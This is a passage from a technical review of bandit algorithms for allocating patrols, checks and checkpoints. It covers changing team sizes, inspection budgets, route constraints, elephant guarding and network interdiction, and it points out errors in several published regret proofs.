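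(1 + (e − 2)b/a)γG + (K/γ) ln(K/b).

With the best γ, this becomes 2√(1 + (e − 2)b/a)·√(bTK ln(K/b)), which equals the bound for Exp3.M when a = b.

Like the proof for Exp3.M, this one uses the final weights of the best locations to bound the sum of all weights from below. It takes each final log weight to be bγ/K times the location's total estimated reward, but the algorithm added only kₜγ/K times the estimate in each round, which is less whenever fewer than b patrols were working. With the correct weights, a reward in round t counts in the benchmark for only kₜ/b of its value. The corrected proof therefore compares the defender with someone who picks kₜ locations at random in each round from the best fixed set of b, and a good priority list can do much better than this random choice.

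Suppose there are three locations, with one patrol on odd days and two on even days. Attackers strike location 1 on every odd day, for a reward of 1, and locations 2 and 3 on every even day, for a reward of 0.75 each. A defender who always ranks location 1 first earns 1 on odd days and 0.75 on even days. In Exp3.M-VP, an odd-day attack adds γ/3 to the log weight of location 1 on average, while an even-day attack adds 0.75 × 2γ/3 = γ/2 to the log weights of locations 2 and 3. Their lead over location 1 grows, so the lone patrol on odd days goes to one of them and finds nothing. The algorithm ends up earning 1.5 every two days instead of 1.75. Over a million rounds, it earns about 125,000 less than the defender who ranks location 1 first, while the stated bound on this difference is about 4,900.

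This failure occurs only if attackers' targets depend on the size of the team. If attackers behave the same way every day, a larger kₜ speeds up learning equally at every location and leaves the ranking unchanged. But smugglers may well know that only one patrol works on Sundays. A defender who suspects this can run a separate copy of Exp3.M for each team size. If the roster doesn't depend on the random draws, the bound still holds for each copy, and in the example the two bounds add up to about 6,300. Learning is slower because each copy uses only its own rounds. With 20 locations, 1,000 rounds, and three, four or five patrols equally often, the bounds add up to about 1,620, compared with 941 for four patrols every time.

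### A test on messages inside a car

Wang and Masoud tested Exp3.M-VP on traffic recorded from a real car's internal network while someone injected forged messages. The 26 message identifiers in the traffic served as locations, and the attacks targeted two of them, the engine-speed gauge and the gear indicator. In each of 7,000 rounds, Exp3.M checked three identifiers, while Exp3.M-VP checked one to three, averaging about two.

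Exp3.M had a slightly higher average reward than Exp3.M-VP at first, but the two averages approached the same value even though Exp3.M-VP made about a third fewer checks. Both algorithms had found the two forged identifiers after about 3,500 rounds. They also earned more than Exp3, UCB and a third algorithm, as expected, because those three checked only one identifier per round.

The test was easy for a changing team, because once the defender knows the two identifiers, a third check finds nothing. Some gap in performance should remain, since a defender with one check cannot cover both. In further runs, Exp3.M made four, five, six or seven checks per round, and Exp3.M-VP made the same number give or take one. The two algorithms again performed almost equally, but even the smallest team could cover both identifiers. In all these tests, the number of checks was random and independent of the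 attacks, so the tests could not reveal the error in the proof.

### When checks cost money

In *Budget-Constrained Multi-Armed Bandits with Multiple Plays*, Zhou and Tomlin (2017) give the defender a budget B for the whole run. Checking location i costs hᵢ, a number between a known minimum h_min and 1. Costs can change from round to round, and the defender sees them only for the locations it checks.

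Their algorithm, Exp3.M.B, chooses k locations in the same way as Exp3.M. It then divides both the reward and the cost of each check by the coverage probability, giving x̂ᵢ and ĥᵢ, and multiplies the weight by

exp(kγ(x̂ᵢ − ĥᵢ)/K).

The run ends as soon as the chosen checks would cost more than the remaining budget. The pseudocode has a misprint that updates the capped locations instead of the uncapped ones, which are updated in the text and the proof.

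An empty check now lowers a location's weight, which never happens in Exp3.M. For example, with five locations, two patrols and γ = 0.2, one location might have a coverage of 0.25 and an inspection cost of 0.2. A catch worth 1 multiplies that location's weight by 1.29, and an empty check multiplies it by 0.94. The algorithm therefore gradually checks a location less often after attackers leave it, even if patrols catch nobody elsewhere.

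If g is an upper limit on the total reward of the best fixed set, the stated regret bound is

2.63√(1 + B/(g·h_min))·√(gK ln(K/k)) + k,

which grows as √(BK ln(K/k)). When every check costs the same, the budget only determines the number of rounds. Suppose four patrols cover 20 locations, each check costs 0.25 and the budget is 1,000. The money lasts 1,000 rounds, and the bound is about 1,340. Ordinary Exp3.M, which ignores costs, has a bound of 941 for the same run, so a defender with equal costs has no need for Exp3.M.B.

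The regret bound stated for Exp3.M.B can fail when inspection costs differ between locations. Suppose one patrol chooses between a distant bay, where each check earns 0.9 and costs 0.6, and a nearby harbour, where each check earns 0.3 and costs 0.1. A budget of 10,000 pays for 100,000 checks at the harbour, which earn 30,000, or about 16,700 checks at the bay, which earn 15,000. Exp3.M.B still gradually moves to the bay, because reward minus cost is higher there (0.3 compared with 0.2). It earns at most about 17,000, so its regret is at least 13,000, while the stated bound is about 1,100.

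The error comes from how the proof handles the two stopping times. The proof first compares the algorithm with the best set over the longer of the two runs. It then stops counting the algorithm's total when the algorithm's budget runs out, but keeps counting the best set's. In the example, the harbour patrol continues for roughly 80,000 rounds after Exp3.M.B has stopped.

Subtracting cost from reward treats one unit of budget as worth one unit of reward. In the example, a unit of budget can buy 3 units of reward at the harbour, so money is worth more than the update assumes. A defender can correct for this by multiplying the costs by a factor. Any factor above 1.2 makes the harbour look better than the bay. The defender has to set the factor from past records. No regret bound covers this adjustment, so it needs testing in simulation. Zhou and Tomlin's other algorithm, UCB-MB, ranks locations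 by reward per unit of cost, but it assumes that rewards and costs are random and, like plain UCB, it chooses deterministically.

If the defender can spend leftover money on something else of equal value, the right goal is to maximize reward minus cost over a fixed number of rounds. The defender can then run ordinary Exp3.M with (1 + xᵢ − hᵢ)/2 as the reward, which always lies between 0 and 1. The regret in the original units is at most twice the usual bound.

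Zhou and Tomlin also offer a version for defenders who cannot bound g. It assumes that every possible set earns at least as much as it costs in every round, which is false if patrols sometimes find nothing.

### Patrols that must follow routes

Suppose a river is divided into six zones in a row, and a ranger team can search two neighbouring zones a day. Any patrol that searches zone 1 must also search zone 2, so the coverage of zone 2 can never be lower than that of zone 1. Exp3.M might assign coverage of 0.9 to zone 1 and 0.2 to zone 2, which no mix of routes can provide. With complicated routes and shifts, even finding out which coverage vectors are possible can be hard.

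Xu and colleagues' algorithm, FPL-UE ("follow the perturbed leader with uniform exploration"), does not use coverage vectors. It keeps a total estimated reward for each location and chooses among the feasible sets, which are the sets of locations that the patrols can cover. Before the first round, the defender lists K feasible sets, with location 1 in the first set, location 2 in the second and so on. Each round then has three steps.

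1. With probability γ, pick a set at random from the list. Otherwise, add a fresh random number to each location's total and pick the feasible set with the highest sum.
2. Check the locations in that set.
3. For each checked location, multiply the reward by an estimate of 1/pᵢ and add the result to its total.

Suppose the totals for the six river zones are 3, 1, 4, 0, 2 and 5, and the random numbers are 0.5, 2.1, 0.3, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Adding them gives scores of 3.5, 3.1, 4.3, 1.9, 2.2 and 5.4. Zones 3 and 6 score highest, but they are too far apart for one route. Of the five possible routes, zones 5 and 6 have the highest sum, 7.6, just ahead of zones 2 and 3 with 7.4.

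Only the search for the highest sum depends on the patrol's constraints, so the planner can change the rules about routes without changing the learning method. For the river, the computer can compare all five routes. For a large park, it can use a path-finding method or integer programming.

The choice of exploration list also affects the minimum coverage each zone is guaranteed. If the list contains the routes 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 twice each, exploration gives every zone a coverage of at least γ/3. If it contains each of the five routes once and repeats 5–6, zone 1 is in only one of the six entries, so its guaranteed minimum falls to γ/6.

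As in the perturbed-leader methods for unconstrained sets, the defender estimates 1/pᵢ by geometric resampling, counting repeated draws until location i comes up again. For each draw, the computer repeats all of step 1. It uses the same series of draws for all the checked locations.

To limit computation, FPL-UE stops after M draws and uses M as the count for any location that has not appeared. The average estimated reward is then 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^M times the true reward. When coverage pᵢ is 0.04, the estimate is on average 36% too low with M = 25 and less than 2% too low with M = 100.

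### The guarantee for FPL-UE and its tests

Let m be the largest number of places that attackers can strike in one round, and let 1/η be the average of the random numbers. Xu and colleagues state that the regret is at most

γmT + 2Tk·exp(−Mγ/K) + k(ln K + 1)/η + ηmT·min(m, k).

The terms account for, in order, the rounds spent exploring, the error from stopping after M draws, the effect of the random numbers on the choice, and the effect of not yet knowing the current round's rewards. For 100 locations, ten patrols, one attack per round and 1,000 rounds, the recommended settings are γ = 0.1, η = 0.24 and M of about 9,200. These settings give a bound of about 576, out of at most 1,000.

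The last term depends on a false assumption in the proof, that the estimated rewards in one round sum to at most m and so can change the next choice only slightly. The true rewards do sum to at most m, but the estimates can be far larger. At the minimum coverage of γ/K = 0.001, a catch worth 1 counts as about 1,000, while the random numbers average only about 4, so a single such catch can determine the choice for a long time.

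One possible repair is to use much larger random numbers, averaging on the order of K/γ. The bound still grows as √T, but with one attack per round it is larger by a factor of order √K. In the example that factor is ten, so over 1,000 rounds the bound exceeds the number of attacks and guarantees nothing.

Xu and colleagues also compare FPL-UE with a defender who has perfect foresight. They state that when patrols can go anywhere, FPL-UE earns at least k/K of that defender's reward, minus a term that grows as √T. Choosing k locations uniformly at random earns the same fraction on average without the subtracted term, so this result is not a reason to use a learning algorithm.

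The experiments are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 targets and ten patrols for 1,000 rounds, with attackers who could strike one, five or 15 targets at once. Some attackers chose at random, one always struck the same targets, and others responded to the defender's past coverage. FPL-UE's average regret fell against all of them. An earlier version without the exploration step did not improve within 1,000 rounds against the attacker who always struck the same targets or the one who chose the best response to past coverage.

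They also compared FPL-UE with a defender who fitted a model of human decision-making to the attacks. That defender knew the attackers' payoffs and all past attacks, but did only slightly better against two types of attacker and had no clear advantage against the other three. Each plot shows one randomly generated game, though the paper reports similar trends in others. The paper mentions no restrictions on which ten targets the simulated patrols could protect, so the simulations do not test FPL-UE's main advantage over Exp3.M.

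### Splitting guards between exploring and exploiting

In a round of exploration, FPL-UE sends the whole team to a set from the list. HERDS, the elephant-guarding algorithm by Purathekandy and Subramani, splits the team. It sets γₜ to the crop damage in the last round divided by the largest damage in any round so far, and assigns γₜk guards, rounded down, to explore. The other guards go to the segments with the highest totals after adding random numbers, and the explorers go to segments chosen at random from the rest.

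Suppose there are six guards and the largest loss in any round so far is 600 kg of crops. After a loss of 350 kg, γₜ is 0.58 and three guards explore. After a loss of 90 kg, γₜ is 0.15 and no guards explore, because 0.9 rounds down to zero. The paper claims that each segment's coverage is always at least γₜ/(K − (1 − γₜ)k), but this rounding makes the claim false. If every successful raid destroys the same amount, all six guards go to random places after each one, however much they have already learned.

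HERDS splits untraceable damage equally among the unguarded segments. It also scales rewards by the largest catch and the largest loss so far, and this kind of moving scale gives early catches too much weight.

Purathekandy and Subramani tested HERDS with three to eight guards on their 57 boundary segments, in a simulation based on elephant movements in the Western Ghats of India. Some simulated elephants wandered without regard to guards, while others remembered and avoided places where they had met guards. The paper reports that HERDS had 15–45% less regret than FPL-UE, but its results cover a wider range. The table shows the reduction in final regret across the different numbers of guards.

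| Limit M on repeated draws | Wandering elephants | Elephants that remember guards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14–50% | 34–56% |
| 8 | 55–64% | 14–33% |
| 15 | 63–76% | 16–26% |

HERDS did better than FPL-UE in every case, but the comparison disadvantaged FPL-UE. For five guards, 57 segments, 100 rounds and one raid per round, the theory behind FPL-UE gives a recommended M of about 1,600. With M = 3 and even coverage, the estimates average only about a quarter of the true reward. HERDS used the same values of M and was also sensitive to them. With five guards against elephants that remember, its regret was 0.245 for M = 3 but more than twice that for M = 8 and M = 15.

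Crop damage is a better measure than regret when elephants react to the guards. With six guards against elephants that remember, HERDS reduced the average loss from 650 kg to 350 kg, 30% less than the loss with FPL-UE. HERDS came close to its best performance after 40 to 50 ten-day rounds, or more than a year, while FPL-UE took 60 to 80 rounds.

Most of the reduction in regret probably comes from splitting the team within a round, although Purathekandy and Subramani's conclusion attributes it to letting recent damage set the amount of exploration. When they added the damage rule to FPL-UE but still sent the whole team exploring at once, the final regret stayed close to that of ordinary FPL-UE. A defender could split the team by always reserving one guard for exploration, which would also remove the problem with rounding.

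The claim that regret grows more slowly than T no longer holds after these changes. The bound for HERDS adds k(γ₁ + … + γ_T) to terms taken from FPL-UE, whose proof already has the error described above. Keeping γₜ below some constant is not enough, although the paper says it is. If γₜ averages 0.3 with five guards, the added term is 1.5T, which is linear in T. For growth of order √T, γₜ would have to shrink roughly as 1/√t, which the defender cannot arrange because γₜ depends on how much the elephants eat. The guarantee therefore holds only if the guards already succeed in making the damage fade away.

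### Checkpoints along the same road

Exp3.M also assumes that the reward at one location does not depend on which other locations the defender checks. This assumption fails for checkpoints along the same road. If each of two checkpoints stops half of the smugglers who reach it, the first catches 50% of all smugglers and the second catches 25%, because only half reach it. If the first were closed, the second would catch 50%.

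Guo, An and Tran-Thanh solve this in *Playing Repeated Network Interdiction Games with Semi-Bandit Feedback* by learning how much traffic uses each path instead of how much each checkpoint catches. The defender must know the possible paths and the share of passing smugglers each checkpoint stops, and can then calculate what any set of checkpoints would catch from a given flow of traffic.

Suppose path 1 passes checkpoint A, and path 2 passes A and then B. A catches 50% of the smugglers who reach it, and B catches 40%. If A catches 40 smugglers and B catches 6, then 80 reached A and 15 reached B. Since A caught half the smugglers on path 2, 30 took path 2 and the other 50 took path 1.

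The SBGA algorithm spends some rounds opening checkpoint sets chosen so that their combined reports determine the traffic on every path. In the other rounds, it adds random numbers to its traffic estimates and opens the set that is best for the resulting values. Its regret bound over T rounds grows as T^(2/3). In the simplest case, where one set of checkpoints reveals the traffic on all P paths, the bound is 5√P·T^(2/3). With 20 paths and at most one unit of traffic per round, this bound becomes smaller than the total traffic only after about 11,200 rounds.

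In simulations with 20 paths and 100 checkpoints, of which 10 or 20 were open, SBGA learned much faster. After about 50 rounds, its average regret was less than 20% of what the best fixed set earned. Guo and colleagues also found that SBGA beat FPL-UE on networks with 20 checkpoints, five of them open. Errors of up to 30% in the assumed stopping rates increased regret, but SBGA still did better than the two other algorithms in that test.

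### Matching the method to the constraint

| Situation | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Team size changes, and attacks do not depend on it | Exp3.M-VP | The proof supports only a weaker benchmark than the priority list |
| Team size changes, and attackers may know the roster | A separate copy of Exp3.M for each size | Each copy learns only from its own rounds |
| All checks cost the same | Exp3.M, with T set by the budget | None beyond those of Exp3.M |
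| Costs differ, and leftover money has other uses | Exp3.M with (1 + reward − cost)/2 as the reward | Needs costs and rewards in the same units |
| Costs differ, and the budget is fixed | Exp3.M.B with costs multiplied by a price | No valid regret bound, so simulate first |
| Patrols must follow routes or shifts | FPL-UE | Repaired bound is useful only in long runs |
| Guards cannot trace damage to a location | HERDS, with at least one guard always exploring | Regret may grow in proportion to T |
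| Several checkpoints lie on the same path | SBGA | Needs known paths and stopping rates |
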